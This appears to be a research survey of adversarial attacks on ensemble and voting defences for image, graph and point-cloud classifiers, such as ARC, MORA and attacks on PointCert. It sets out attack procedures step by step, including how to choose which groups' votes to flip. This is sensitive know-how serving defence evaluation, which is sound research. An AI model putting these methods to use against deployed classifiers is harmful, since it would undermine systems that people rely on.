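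A better optimiser would not help. If each classifier's score is the input's distance from that classifier's boundary, the average cross-entropy loss is 0.62 at the diagonal point and 0.56 at (1.2, 0). The diagonal point has the highest average loss the attacker can reach, so even a perfect optimiser would choose it and fail.

The example resembles a partition-based defence, where each base classifier sees only its own part of the input. If the winning label leads by a single vote, switching either of these two votes to the rival would change the prediction, but the averaged attack switches neither. The same can happen when the attacker can add only a limited number of points. If it takes two added points to change a group's vote, an attacker with two points gains a vote only by placing both in the same group instead of splitting them between two.

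### The ARC attack on randomised ensembles

Dbouk and Shanbhag studied randomised ensembles, which pick one member at random for each input and return its label instead of taking a vote. The expected accuracy on an input is the total probability of picking a member that labels it correctly, so every member an attacker fools lowers the expected accuracy.

Evaluators had attacked these ensembles by maximising the average loss, which they could compute exactly because the ensembles had only a few members. Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that for linear classifiers, each step of this attack is equivalent to attacking a single blended classifier that may not belong to the ensemble. The attack can therefore miss a harmful change to the input, even when every member starts out correct.

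Their alternative, ARC, goes through the members one by one, starting with the one the ensemble picks most often. For each member, the attacker estimates the nearest point where that member's label would change and adjusts the current perturbation to reach it. The attacker keeps the adjustment only if the ensemble's expected accuracy does not rise. For two-class linear classifiers that all start out correct, ARC always finds a harmful change if one exists. For neural networks, it repeats the procedure in small steps with linear approximations, and this guarantee no longer applies.

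The main test used a randomised ensemble whose first network was adversarially trained and whose second was trained on attacks against the first. On CIFAR-10, with each pixel value allowed to change by at most 8/255, the first network alone had 45.66% accuracy under PGD. The ensemble had 61.10% under the average-loss attack, an apparent gain of 15 points, but only 40.71% under ARC. ARC was the stronger attack on all five network architectures and all four image data sets tested. Running the average-loss attack from ten random starting points optimised the wrong objective more thoroughly and made the attack slightly weaker, with accuracy at 62.95%.

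A simple calculation would have shown that the 61% was too high. The ensemble picked its first member about 90% of the time, and *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2023) reports that the second member has no robustness of its own. An attacker can run PGD on the first member and attack the second only on inputs where that fails. PGD fails on 45.66% of inputs, so the ensemble's robust accuracy is at most 0.9 × 45.66% + 0.1 × 54.34%, or about 46.5%.

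The 2023 paper also shows when random selection between two classifiers can help. On some inputs, an attacker can fool either classifier but cannot fool both with the same change, as in the plane example. If the share of such inputs exceeds the difference between the two classifiers' error rates under attack, the best policy is to pick each classifier half the time. Otherwise, the best policy is to use the better classifier alone.

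ARC's figures do not carry over to voting defences, but the flaw in the average loss does. It may matter more there, because fooling some of the voters achieves nothing unless it changes the outcome. If a randomised ensemble picks its members equally often, fooling 40% of them lowers its accuracy on that input by 40 points, while the same attack would not change the outcome of a vote between two labels.

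### Attacks on hard votes

Devvrit and colleagues attacked ensembles that take a hard vote. They combined three adversarially trained image networks, each of which sees the whole image, and changed each pixel value by at most about 8/255. Existing attacks targeted the sum of the three networks' scores instead of the vote.

Their own results show that the sum can be a poor substitute for the vote. Their attack reduced the accuracy of a classifier that used the summed scores to 51.9%. On the same altered images, the three networks had individual accuracies of 65.5%, 66.8% and 48.8%. The least robust network had pulled the sum towards the wrong class, while the other two were mostly still right and would have outvoted it.

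They proposed three ways to extend a single-model attack:

- At each step, attack whichever network still gives the correct label with the least confidence.
- Add up the attack's objective over all three networks and optimise the total.
- Attack every possible pair of networks, since two wrong votes can decide the outcome.

The choice of extension had a large effect on measured accuracy. AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks, left the vote with 65.22% accuracy when applied to the summed scores and 57.32% when applied to the least confident network at each step. The best single network in the vote had 54.86% accuracy under AutoAttack. Devvrit and colleagues concluded that voting had improved robustness, but the improvement was only about 2.5 points, while the two versions of the attack differed by almost 8, so a somewhat better attack could remove it.

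No extension was best for every ensemble. With a weaker attack (PGD) on three TRADES networks, the summed scores gave 57.18% and the least-confident rule gave 58.88%. Attacking every pair is practical with three networks, but attacking every set of 200 from 400 groups is not, because there are roughly 10¹¹⁹ such sets.

Two years later, Yu and colleagues re-evaluated several published ensemble defences and found that tests with standard attacks had greatly overestimated their robustness. These defences train their members to have dissimilar gradients, which partly cancel when an attacker adds them up. Their attack, MORA, instead weights each member by how strongly a change in its output would affect the ensemble's output. On CIFAR-10, MORA reduced the accuracy of most of the defences to at or near 0% by changing pixel values (on a scale from 0 to 1) by up to 0.02, whether the ensembles combined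 their members' probabilities, raw scores or votes.

When the members' raw scores were added up, MORA could fool the ensemble while most members were still correct. That cannot happen in a majority vote, which is another reason not to treat summed scores and votes as interchangeable. The near-zero results show that an ensemble can resist several strong attacks and still have almost no robustness. They do not refute Devvrit and colleagues' figures, because Yu and colleagues focused on defences that avoid adversarial training.

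### A transfer attack on 800 graph networks

Gosch and colleagues ran into these obstacles when they tested their defence against poisoned graphs. They used Meta-PGD, a gradient attack, to choose edges that would harm a single ordinary graph network. They then added the same edges to the training graph of their own defence, which spreads the edges over 800 groups, and its accuracy barely changed.

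The paper gives two reasons for the attack's failure. The attack was not adaptive, because it targeted one network instead of the ensemble, and the division into groups dilutes any fixed set of edges. Dilution is a strength of the defence, but the lack of adaptation is a weakness of the test. Because the experiment cannot separate their effects, it is weak evidence about how close the certificates are to the true limit.

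A gradient attack on the defence itself would have to compute how each added edge changes the trained networks. The defence trains two networks per group, one before filling in the group's missing edges and one after. Each network takes 200 passes over the data, so 800 groups take 320,000 passes. The attacker would have to differentiate through all this training and through the assignment of edges to groups, and Gosch and colleagues know of no established way to do so.

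The problem may be easier to solve than this suggests. Gosch and colleagues partition the edges with a hash that uses only node features, though they call the partitioning random. An attacker who knows these features can therefore compute the group of every possible edge in advance. The problem then splits into 800 smaller ones, linked only by the vote.

Attacks on test inputs don't have to trace the training, because the base classifiers are already fixed. PointCert is therefore easier to attack directly, and Zhang and colleagues' generalised attacks do so by searching for critical points within the groups.

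### When "hard to attack" is evidence of robustness

An attack can fail because few harmful changes exist or because the attacker could not find them. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) does not always distinguish between these explanations. An adversarial patch is a printed pattern that can, for instance, stop a detector from noticing the person who carries it. The paper's benchmark covers 11 defences, 13 attacks and 11 detectors, including adaptive attacks on the empirical defences.

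The adaptive attacks easily bypassed some defences, such as SAC, but left PAD largely unaffected. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to PAD's large segmentation model, which makes gradient-based attacks difficult to optimise. They also found DIFFender less susceptible than NutNet because the randomness of its diffusion model complicates the attack. They conclude that defences with complex or random models are relatively robust.

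Both explanations are about the attacker's search. They would hold just as well if harmful patches were common but hard to find with gradients, which is what Athalye and colleagues found in most of the defences they examined. Attackers usually handle randomness by averaging over random draws, and a stronger optimiser might succeed against PAD.

The benchmark gives a better kind of reason why two other defences, Zmask and Jedi, resist adaptive attacks. Zmask looks for unusually strong activations inside the network, and Jedi looks for image regions with unusually high entropy, meaning irregular, information-rich texture. Zheng and colleagues argue that a patch needs these properties to work, so an attacker who suppresses them to avoid detection also weakens the patch. This argument is about which harmful patches exist, but it is not a proof. Neither defence was strong, despite resisting adaptive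 attacks. Under the ordinary attacks that hide people, detection scores averaged 56.7 out of 100 with Zmask and 58.9 with Jedi, compared with 76.5 for NutNet.

A voting defence's certificate proves that no harmful change exists up to the certified size. Beyond that size, a failed attack is strong evidence of robustness only if it searched well for harmful changes.

Researchers have developed checks for misleading gradients, and *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (2022) describes them as a requirement for new randomised defences. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) argues that a defence can pass these checks without being robust.

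One check for misleading gradients is to run an attack that uses no gradients. If it succeeds more often than the gradient attacks, the gradients were probably misleading. Devvrit and colleagues did this with RayS, which uses only the predicted labels. Under RayS, their three-network vote kept 62.57% accuracy on a sample of about 2,500 images, compared with 57.32% under their strongest gradient attack. This result gives no sign of misleading gradients, but a black-box attack that is weak against votes could easily fail to reveal them.

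## Critical points, and how attackers combine them across groups

To attack PointCert's groups directly, an attacker has to know which points a base classifier's vote depends on. Researchers call these critical points. Broadly, removing or adding one has a large effect on the classifier's output, but papers use the term for different sets of points.

### The points that supply the maxima

Qi and colleagues define the critical set as the points that supply the K maxima in PointNet's pooling layer. K is 1,024 in the standard network, but a made-up example with K = 2 and four points is enough to show how the definition works.

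| Point | First value | Second value |
|---|---|---|
| a | 5 | 1 |
| b | 4 | 2 |
| c | 1 | 6 |
| d | 2 | 3 |

The maxima are 5 (from a) and 6 (from c), so a and c are critical. Suppose the final layers return "chair" if the maxima sum to at least 9.5 and "sofa" otherwise.

| Points removed | Maxima | Sum | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5, 6 | 11 | chair |
| b | 5, 6 | 11 | chair |
| a | 4, 6 | 10 | chair |
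| c | 5, 3 | 8 | sofa |
| a and b | 2, 6 | 8 | sofa |

Removing b has no effect, while removing c changes the label. Point a is also critical, but when it is removed, b takes its place with a value almost as high, and the label stays the same. Removing a and b together changes the label, even though b was not in the critical set. The set therefore doesn't show how much each point matters, and a point outside it can become important once another point is removed.

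Similarly, an added point changes the pooled values only if at least one of its feature values exceeds the current maximum for that feature. Qi and colleagues fed the network positions from throughout a cube around the object to map the region where an added point has no effect and so does not help an attacker.

All this holds exactly for a network that processes each point separately before pooling. The full version of PointNet also has two small alignment networks that use the whole cloud to transform the points and their features, so removing one point can slightly change the values of all the others.

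### Importance scores from gradients

In *PointCloud Saliency Maps*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2018) scored every point instead of listing the critical ones. They defined a point's contribution as the loss without the point minus the loss with it. A point with a large positive contribution helps the network find the correct label.

Deleting a point is all-or-nothing and has no gradient, so they approximated it by moving the point towards the centre of the cloud, where it should reveal little about the object's shape. To check the approximation, they took clouds of 1,024 points and either deleted 100 points or moved the same 100 to the centre. PointNet gave both versions the same label in more than 95% of cases. The score for point i is

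sᵢ = −(∂L/∂rᵢ) · rᵢ²

where L is the loss and rᵢ is the point's distance from the centre. The score is high if the loss rises quickly as the point moves inwards.

Because the importance of a point depends on which others remain, Zheng and colleagues deleted five points at a time and recalculated the scores after each deletion. They compared this method with random deletion and with repeatedly deleting the points that supplied the most maxima, a method based on Qi and colleagues' critical set. With 200 of 1,024 points deleted, PointNet's accuracy on ModelNet40 was 87.7% with random deletion, 58.1% with the count of maxima and 44.3% with the gradient score. The gradient score also works on networks that do not pool separately processed points, and it reduced the accuracy of two of them, PointNet++ and DGCNN, to 58.5% and 64.2%.

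The two definitions are closely related in a network like the one in the example. Moving b very slightly changes neither maximum, so its gradient is zero. Only the critical points a and c can have a non-zero gradient, and the gradient score ranks them by how strongly the loss depends on their values. But a gradient measures the effect of a tiny movement, while deleting a critical point lowers its maximum to the next highest value. That drop is 1 for a and 3 for c, a difference that can't be determined from gradients at the original positions.

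Tan and Kotthaus (2021), in *Explainability-Aware One Point Attack for Point Cloud Neural Networks*, objected to both ways of finding critical points. The pooled values pass through several more layers, so a point can supply a maximum but have little influence on the label. Gradients suffer from saturation, which means that when a network is very confident, small movements of even an important point barely change the output. Tan and Kotthaus instead used integrated gradients, which add up the gradients along a path from a neutral input to the actual one, including the part where the network is not yet confident.

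One attack ranked points by integrated gradients and moved only the highest-ranked one, fooling PointNet on 98.7% of the ModelNet40 clouds tried. An earlier attack that selected points through the pooling layer succeeded in 19.0% of cases with 50 points. The attacks also differed in how far they moved points, so this comparison does not show that integrated gradients select better ones. On average, the new attack left its point about 0.85 from the nearest original point, roughly 90 times the figure for the earlier attack. Against PointNet++, the new attack succeeded 99.1% of the time, but it left the moved point about 16 units away from an object whose coordinates run from −1 to 1. A point that far away may fool the network regardless of its original position.

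### Removing points until the label changes

Wicker and Kwiatkowska (2019), in *Robustness of 3D Deep Learning in an Adversarial Setting*, defined a critical point as one whose removal changes the pooled values. For PointNet this gives the same set as Qi and colleagues' definition, except where two points tie for a maximum. Their attack, iterative salience occlusion, then looks for a small set of points whose removal changes the label:

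1. Find the critical points of the current cloud and rank them by importance.
2. Go through the list and delete each point, unless deleting it would raise the network's score for the correct class. Stop when the label becomes wrong.
3. If the label is still correct at the end of the list, find the critical points of the remaining cloud and continue.
4. Once the label is wrong, put back every deleted point that can return without making the label correct again.
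5. If time remains, start again from the full cloud with a different ranking, in search of a smaller set.

In the four-point example, an attack that started with point a would delete a and then c, which would change the label to "sofa". Step 4 would put a back, because deleting c alone is enough to make the label wrong. Only c would remain deleted.

Wicker and Kwiatkowska argue that the method must find the smallest possible set if it tries every order of deletion. Their proof does not account for step 2, which can reject a deletion that the smallest set requires. There are also far too many orders to try in practice, and they stopped the search after five seconds per cloud on ModelNet40.

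Even so, the attack lowered accuracy much more than random deletion did. With a quarter of the points removed, PointNet labelled 79.4% of 200 test objects correctly under random deletion, but only 17.9% under the attack. In one case, deleting 32 of 2,048 points changed the predicted label for a man in a winter coat to "plant".

PointNet's critical set typically contained 450 to 500 of the 2,048 points, so an attacker who deletes a quarter of the cloud could remove the whole original critical set. Wicker and Kwiatkowska explain that accuracy does not fall straight to zero because each deletion lets another point become critical, as b did in the example.

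Some evidence suggests that attacks find critical points even when they aren't designed to. Kim and colleagues, whose attack searches for the smallest number of points to move, compared the points it selected with PointNet's critical set. About half of the selected points were critical, and 80% were critical or close to a critical point. The second figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because they counted a point as close if it was among the five nearest neighbours of a critical point. If a quarter of all points are critical and spread evenly over the object, most randomly chosen points would pass this test too.

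### Critical points in a group of 25

Whether a point is critical depends on the other points present, so splitting a cloud can change which points are critical. Suppose a defence divides the example cloud into the groups {a, c} and {b, d}. In the second group, the maxima are 4, from b, and 3, from d, so both points are critical, though neither was critical in the full cloud.

Splitting the cloud into groups can add critical points but not remove them, as long as the network processes each point separately and uses the same weights for the groups as for the whole cloud. A point that supplies the highest value in the whole cloud also supplies the highest value in any group that contains it, so it stays critical. Other points become critical because the points with higher values are in different groups.

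In PointCert's default setting, each group has about 25 points. If the base classifier has 1,024 pooled values, each point supplies about 41 of them on average, so probably very few points supply none. Qi and colleagues' definition of critical points then includes nearly the whole group, which gives an attacker little help in choosing between its members.

A single point also matters more in a small group. A cloud of 10,000 points is highly redundant because each point has close neighbours that produce almost the same values. Qi and colleagues found that PointNet lost only 2.4 to 3.8 percentage points of accuracy when half of its 1,024 input points were missing. A PointCert group has one four-hundredth of the points spread over the same surface, so neighbouring points are about 20 times as far apart. When a point disappears, the next highest value may come from a different part of the object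 and be much lower.

Adding points becomes easier for the same reason. The maxima in a group can't be higher than those in the full cloud, and are usually lower, so there are more positions where a new point would exceed at least one of them. How often this changes the group's label depends on the trained base classifier.

An attacker therefore has to look for critical points in each group, using the base classifier that votes on that group. A list computed by running an ordinary PointNet on the full cloud would miss points that matter only within their group.

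### Adding, deleting and modifying points across groups

Zhang and colleagues built generalised attacks, which extend single-model attacks to act on all the groups of a voting defence. They used these attacks against PointCert, PointGuard and randomised smoothing. In each case, the attack runs the base classifier on a collection of smaller or altered clouds, which are the groups, and combines the results. For randomised smoothing, "group" is a loose term, because each one is a noisy copy of the entire cloud.

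| Defence attacked | What the attack uses as groups | Points per group | How many groups contain a given original point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised smoothing | copies of the cloud with random noise | 10,000 | all |
| PointGuard | random subsets | 256 | about 2.6% |
| PointCert | disjoint parts chosen by the hash | about 25 | one |

The attacker can compute PointCert's original groups exactly but can only sample those of the other two defences. Zhang and colleagues used considerable noise in their experiments, with a standard deviation of 0.25 for each coordinate.

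**Point addition** extends Xiang and colleagues' attack and places one point at a time:

1. Take the test cloud, including any points that the attack has already added.
2. Create the groups from this cloud.
3. Choose a starting position for a new point, add the point to the groups, and calculate the base classifier's average loss over them.
4. Use the gradient to move the new point to a position where the average loss is as high as possible.
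5. Add the point to the cloud and return to step 1, until the cloud has t new points.

In symbols, each round looks for the position

x* = argmax over x of (1/s) · Σ L(f(Gᵢ ∪ {x}), y)

where f is the base classifier, G₁ to Gₛ are the groups, y is the correct label and L is the cross-entropy loss.

The original attack, by Xiang and colleagues, instead optimised all the new points together and started them at the positions of critical points, where a nearby addition was more likely to affect the label. It also penalised distance from the object, to make the additions hard to notice, and discarded any point that had barely moved from its start. Zhang and colleagues put no limit on the coordinates, which makes the attack more powerful and matches their definition of point addition.

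The search adds the candidate point to every group. This matches randomised smoothing, where each noisy copy would contain the new point. But PointCert's hash puts the finished point in only one group, so the average loss measures the effect of a larger change than the attacker can make with one point.

**Point deletion** extends Wicker and Kwiatkowska's attack:

1. Create the groups from the test cloud.
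2. Run iterative salience occlusion on each group to find a set of critical points.
3. For every point in the original cloud, count the groups in which the attack identified it as critical.
4. Delete the t points with the highest counts.

Here "critical" has a narrower meaning than in PointNet's pooling layer. Zhang and colleagues say the method finds a set of points whose removal makes the classifier return a wrong label. In a group of 25, nearly every point may supply a maximum, but the attack might need to delete only a few to change the group's vote.

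The count makes most sense when groups overlap. Suppose an attacker creates 100 noisy copies of a cloud and finds that one point is critical in 80 of them and another in 5. Deleting the first point is likely to weaken many more votes. In PointGuard, a point can be critical only in the subsets that contain it, so its count depends partly on how often it was sampled. In PointCert, each point is in one group, so its count can only be 0 or 1, and the attack has no way to rank the critical points it finds.

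The generalised attack deletes all t points after a single count. The original single-model attack checks the label after every deletion and finds new critical points when it reaches the end of its list.

**Point modification** combines the other two attacks:

1. Delete t points with the deletion attack.
2. Add t points to the remaining cloud with the addition attack.

A deletion and an addition together count as one modification, so the perturbation size is t. Zhang and colleagues used the same procedure for point perturbation.

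Their illustration of the attacks suggests that the type of change matters a lot. Adding 2 points or modifying 5 was enough to make a classifier mislabel a desk, but deletion took 185 points. An attacker can place an added point wherever it does the most damage, whereas deleting a point can only reduce maxima to values that other points already supply.

### SubAttack: splitting the cloud to choose what to move

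An attacker can also split a point cloud into groups even when the target classifier does not vote. *Rethinking Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks on Point Cloud Classification* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this in SubAttack, which aims to fool a single classifier with changes that people are unlikely to notice. SubAttack uses the groups only to compute the attack, and the classifier receives the whole cloud.

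SubAttack builds on a simpler attack from the same paper, WAAttack. This moves the points with the largest gradients furthest and adjusts the step size according to how quickly the attack is making progress. SubAttack adds a choice of which points to move:

1. Divide the cloud at random into four disjoint subsets of equal size.
2. For each of the 15 possible combinations of subsets, try one gradient step that moves only the points in that combination.
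3. Score each trial by how much closer it brings the classifier to a wrong label, minus a penalty for distorting the object.
4. Apply a step to the points in the highest-scoring combination.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, for up to 50 rounds.

Chen and colleagues tested both attacks on four undefended classifiers. On ModelNet40, with 1,024 points per cloud, choosing subsets produced slightly smaller changes and took about four to six times as long.

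| Classifier | Success, WAAttack | Success, SubAttack | Total displacement, WAAttack | Total displacement, SubAttack | Seconds, WAAttack | Seconds, SubAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.181 | 0.163 | 0.26 | 0.98 |
| DGCNN | 99.7% | 100.0% | 0.332 | 0.296 | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| PCT | 99.8% | 100.0% | 0.298 | 0.275 | 4.94 | 31.34 |
| CurveNet | 98.5% | 99.8% | 0.273 | 0.261 | 4.96 | 23.96 |

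Most of the improvement over earlier attacks came from WAAttack. On PointNet, the best earlier method in the comparison had a total displacement of 0.560. WAAttack reduced this to 0.181, and SubAttack's subsets reduced it only slightly more, to 0.163.

More subsets gave a finer choice, but the running time grew rapidly. In a separate test on DGCNN, the displacement fell from 0.332 without a split to 0.267 with four subsets and 0.237 with eight. The time per cloud rose from 0.24 seconds to 2.01 and then 13.79, since eight subsets have 255 combinations. The main comparison gave a displacement of 0.296 for four subsets, not 0.267, so the benefit of that split on DGCNN could be from about 11% to 20%.

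Chen and colleagues also tried their attack with PointCert's hash-based split in place of their random one. The random split gave a higher success rate, smaller changes and shorter running times. They attribute this to drawing a new division for each attack, which avoids any bias from fixed groups. The comparison measures only how well each split helps an attacker choose points, so it doesn't show how well a hash works in a defence.

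SubAttack was tested against three defences, none of which votes over parts of the point cloud. With DGCNN on ModelNet40, it succeeded in 98.0% of cases against a filter that removes outlying points, 99.8% against a defence called CCN and 83.9% against DUP-Net. WAAttack succeeded in 90.4% of cases against DUP-Net, so choosing subsets does not always help once the cloud passes through a defence.

SubAttack is also designed for a different limit on the attacker. It keeps movements small, but a step on just one of its four subsets can move 256 points. A successful SubAttack on PointCert could therefore move far more points than PointCert's certificate covers, which is at most 100 with 400 groups.

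The trial step could still be useful against a voting defence. An attacker could try a change in each of PointCert's groups, see how close it brings that group to a different vote, and use the available points on the groups that are easiest to change. The attacker would not need to test combinations of groups, because a change in one group does not affect the base classifier's output for another.

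## How strong the generalised attacks are

Zhang and colleagues ran their generalised attacks on ModelNet40 against PointCert, PointGuard, randomised smoothing and an undefended classifier. PointCert kept the highest accuracy when the attacks added, modified or perturbed points, but PointGuard did better than PointCert when they deleted points. The attacks on PointCert, especially the deletion attack, were probably much weaker than the worst possible change to the input, so these rankings could change under stronger attacks.

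### Results on ModelNet40

The attacks added, modified or perturbed up to 600 points in a cloud of 10,000, and deleted up to 7,000. PointCert's base classifier was a PointNet trained on groups, and Zhang and colleagues set the other two defences to have similar certified accuracy on unaltered clouds. They published the results as curves without a table of values, so the order of the defences is clear but the gaps between them are approximate.

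PointCert can certify at most 200 additions or deletions and 100 modifications, and much of the tested range lies beyond these limits. The attacks are therefore the only evidence for two-thirds of the range for additions, five-sixths for modifications and 97% for deletions. A weak attack distorts the evaluation less at smaller perturbation sizes, where the certificates limit how far accuracy can fall. At 50 perturbed points, PointCert's certified accuracy is 79%, so no attack could have brought the measured accuracy below that.

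Zhang and colleagues say PointCert outperforms randomised smoothing because noise makes smoothing less accurate, and PointGuard because one changed point affects many of its subsets.

The perturbation results add little to the modification results, because Zhang and colleagues used the same attack for both. An attacker who may perturb points freely can also choose only to add points, so worst-case accuracy with t perturbed points is no higher than the lowest accuracy measured with t added, deleted or modified points.

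Deletion shrinks PointCert's groups. After 7,000 deletions, a cloud has 3,000 points left, and an average group has 7 or 8 instead of 25. PointGuard can still draw 256 points for every subset. Zhang and colleagues attribute PointGuard's better result to this difference. Their explanation is plausible, but it doesn't depend on critical points, since random deletion would shrink the groups just as much. The comparison does not include random deletion, so it doesn't show how much the search for critical points contributed. Wicker and Kwiatkowska included that baseline when they tested the original attack on single models.

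Every classifier, including the undefended one, kept much higher accuracy under deletion than under the other attacks with the same number of changes. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the state-of-the-art deletion attack is "not powerful enough". Deletion may also be inherently less harmful. Accuracy figures alone can't distinguish between these explanations, and neither can the certificates, which are the same size for additions and deletions. But the way the deletion attack chooses its points gives a reason to think it is weak against PointCert.

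### Tied counts in the deletion attack

Against PointCert, the deletion attack's counts are all 0 or 1, so all the critical points tie for first place. This follows from the attack's definition, but Zhang and colleagues do not discuss it, measure its effect or give a rule for breaking ties.

How much the attack loses depends on that rule. In the earlier example, 260 groups voted "chair" and 90 voted "sofa". Suppose each "chair" group has five critical points and switches to "sofa" only when all five are gone. The attack then has 1,300 tied points to choose from. With 200 deletions, an attacker can switch 40 votes by clearing all of one group's critical points before moving to the next. Deleting 200 of the 1,300 points at random clears only 0.02 groups on average, so it almost certainly switches no votes.

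Changing the label takes 86 votes, which requires 430 deletions for the methodical attacker and about 1,040 for the random one. If a program stores the points group by group and keeps that order when counts tie, it will clear the groups one by one by accident. PointCert's measured accuracy could therefore depend on this detail of the code.

Once the attack has deleted all 1,300 critical points, every remaining point has a count of 0, so the ranking no longer separates them. If real groups resemble those in the example, then in a test with several thousand deletions, the attack chooses most of the points arbitrarily.

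An attacker can cancel a group's vote by deleting all its points, because empty groups don't vote. Emptying 171 of the "chair" groups leaves "chair" with 89 votes against 90 for "sofa". This takes about 4,275 deletions (171 × 25) and requires only the hash function and the votes, not gradients. A deletion attack that needs more deletions to change this cloud's label is worse than this crude method, which ignores critical points.

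The counts are more informative for PointGuard, whose subsets overlap. In a sample of 10,000 subsets, each point appears in about 256. A point that is critical in 90% of those gets a count of about 230, and one that is critical in 10% gets about 26. PointGuard draws new subsets after the attack, so the attacker can't target particular ones, but a point that is often critical in one sample will probably be so in the next.

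Overlap also makes the best attack harder to find. *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* (2022) considers sets of models trained on overlapping blocks of data. If corrupting a block corrupts every model trained on it, the attacker wants the fewest blocks that together corrupt enough models. This is a version of the set cover problem, which is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. A standard approximation repeatedly picks the block that would corrupt the most remaining models.

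The deletion attack resembles this approximation but never updates its counts. If two points are critical in the same subsets, both get high counts, even though deleting the second may add little once the first is gone. Even so, the ranking step suits PointGuard much better than PointCert. PointGuard still had higher accuracy under deletion, and an attack designed for disjoint groups would probably lower PointCert's accuracy further.

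### Where added points land

The addition attack optimises each new point for all 400 groups, although the point will join only one. The position can still be a good choice, because a point that raises the average loss over all the groups will probably raise the loss in whichever group it joins, especially since the attack may place it far outside the object.

When the attack searches for the next point, only one group has changed, so the average loss is almost the same and the search will tend to return to nearly the same position. Small differences in coordinates then send these nearly identical points to different groups. This is also an inference from the attack's definition, and Zhang and colleagues did not test it.

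What the attacker gives up is control over which groups the points reach. If t points land at random, the average number of groups that receive at least one is

400 × (1 − (399/400)ᵗ)

The table compares random placement with an attacker who chooses the groups.

| Added points | Groups reached at random | Groups reached by choice | Groups with two or more points at random | Groups with two points by choice |
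|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 47 | 50 | 3 | 25 |
| 200 | 158 | 200 | 36 | 100 |
| 600 | 311 | 400 | 177 | 300 |

If one added point can change a group's vote, placing points at random weakens the attack only a little. 50 points still reach about 47 groups, and 200 points reach about 158. Random choice weakens the deletion attack far more, because a group may need several deletions and random choices rarely put enough of them in the same group. Additions have the same problem if a group needs two hostile points. Fifty points placed at random then change the votes of about 3 groups, while placing them in pairs changes 25.

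The addition attack also maximises the loss for the correct label without favouring any wrong label. Moving a vote from "chair" to "sofa" narrows the margin by two, but moving it to another label narrows it by only one. If all the lost votes were scattered over labels other than "sofa", the attacker would have to turn 171 groups instead of 86. Near-identical points will probably push most groups towards the same wrong label, but that label may not be the runner-up. If it starts with no votes, the attacker has to turn 131 "chair" groups.

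If every added point changed its group's vote to the same wrong label, about 280 randomly placed points would overturn even a unanimous vote of 400 groups. So if PointCert still classifies some inputs correctly well beyond 280 additions, the attack's points often fail to change a group's vote, or they change different groups' votes to different labels. There may still be more effective points that the attack failed to find.

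The modification attack has the weaknesses of both methods. If its scattered deletions change few votes, it does little more than an addition attack with t points, even though the certificate allows for two changed votes per modification.

### Buying the cheapest votes

A stronger attack would choose which votes to change before choosing which points to change. Let cᵢ be the smallest number of changes that turns group i's vote from the winner to the runner-up. Because PointCert's groups are disjoint, the number of changes needed to turn several votes is the sum of their cᵢ. The attacker works out how many votes must turn to reverse the majority, then targets the groups with the smallest cᵢ.

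In an example with nine groups, the vote is 6 to 3 and ties go to the original winner. Flipping one vote makes it 5 to 4, and flipping two makes it 4 to 5, so the attacker needs to flip two. The six winning votes take 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 5 changes to flip.

| Calculation or attack | Changes |
|---|---|
| Certificate, which allows for every vote costing one change | 1 certified |
| Cheapest attack, on the votes that cost 2 and 3 | 5 needed |
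| Poor attack, on the votes that cost 4 and 5 | 9 needed |

The label survives any four changes but not the best choice of five. An evaluator who used the poor attack would report that it survives eight, twice the true number. An attack that spreads its changes over the groups could do even worse, making 16 changes without flipping a single vote if it made one fewer change than needed in each group (1 + 2 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 4). A deletion attack that breaks ties at random wastes changes in much the same way.

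*Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* proves the corresponding result for models trained on disjoint blocks of data. If the attacker needs to corrupt two models, the prediction is safe against one fewer change than the two easiest models require in total, which is 2 + 3 − 1 = 4 in the example. So using disjoint groups gives PointCert its strong certificate but also makes the best attack easy to assemble once the attacker knows how many changes each group requires. With overlapping groups, even assembling the attack from those numbers is NP-hard.

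An attacker has more options when the vote is among more than two labels. Changing a group's vote from "chair" to "sofa" might take five added points, while changing it to "table" might take only one. Switching two groups to "table" narrows the gap between "chair" and "sofa" by as much as switching one group to "sofa", but takes two added points instead of five.

*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) solved this version of the problem for attackers who change training labels. Its method, EnsembleCert, starts from the smallest number of label changes needed to make each base classifier predict each possible class. Searching directly for the combination that needs the fewest label changes takes time that grows exponentially with the number of groups.

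A proof shows that, for each rival label, it is enough to find the smallest attack that puts that label ahead of the original winner, without checking whether a third label has overtaken both. If one has, the calculation for that third label will find an attack at least as small. Each group has a short list of options, each with a size and an effect on the margin, and the attacker picks one option per group. This is the multiple-choice knapsack problem, and for each rival label the solution time grows with the square of the number of groups. For PointCert with 400 groups and 39 rival labels, that comes to a few million steps.

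### Finding out what each vote costs

Combining the costs therefore takes little computation, and most of the effort goes into finding them. For deletions, the generalised attack already estimates a group's cost when it finds the group's critical points, since their number is such an estimate, but it then discards this result. An attacker could sort the "chair" groups by this number and delete all the critical points of one group after another, starting with the smallest set. Zhang and colleagues' attack instead pools the points from all the groups and counts them, which loses track of which points belong together.

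When a few deletions are enough to change a group's vote, an attacker could find the exact minimum by trying every combination. A group of 25 points has 25 possible single deletions, 300 pairs and 2,300 triples. PointCert classifies 400 groups in about half a second, so trying all single deletions in every group would take around 13 seconds per point cloud, all pairs two and a half minutes, and all triples about 20 minutes. *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification* applies the same idea to training data, where it takes much more computation because each trial deletion requires training another model.

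An attacker who adds points can't search exhaustively, because a new point can go anywhere. The attacker can instead run the addition attack on each group separately and count the points needed to change its vote. This count is an upper limit on the minimum number needed, because fewer, better-placed points might also change the vote.

Whether such an attack would be much stronger than the published ones depends on how many changes are needed to flip each vote and how much that number varies. If every vote takes one change to flip, the certificate is already exact and the attacker only has to avoid placing two points in the same group. For poisoned training data, the measured numbers differ widely between settings.

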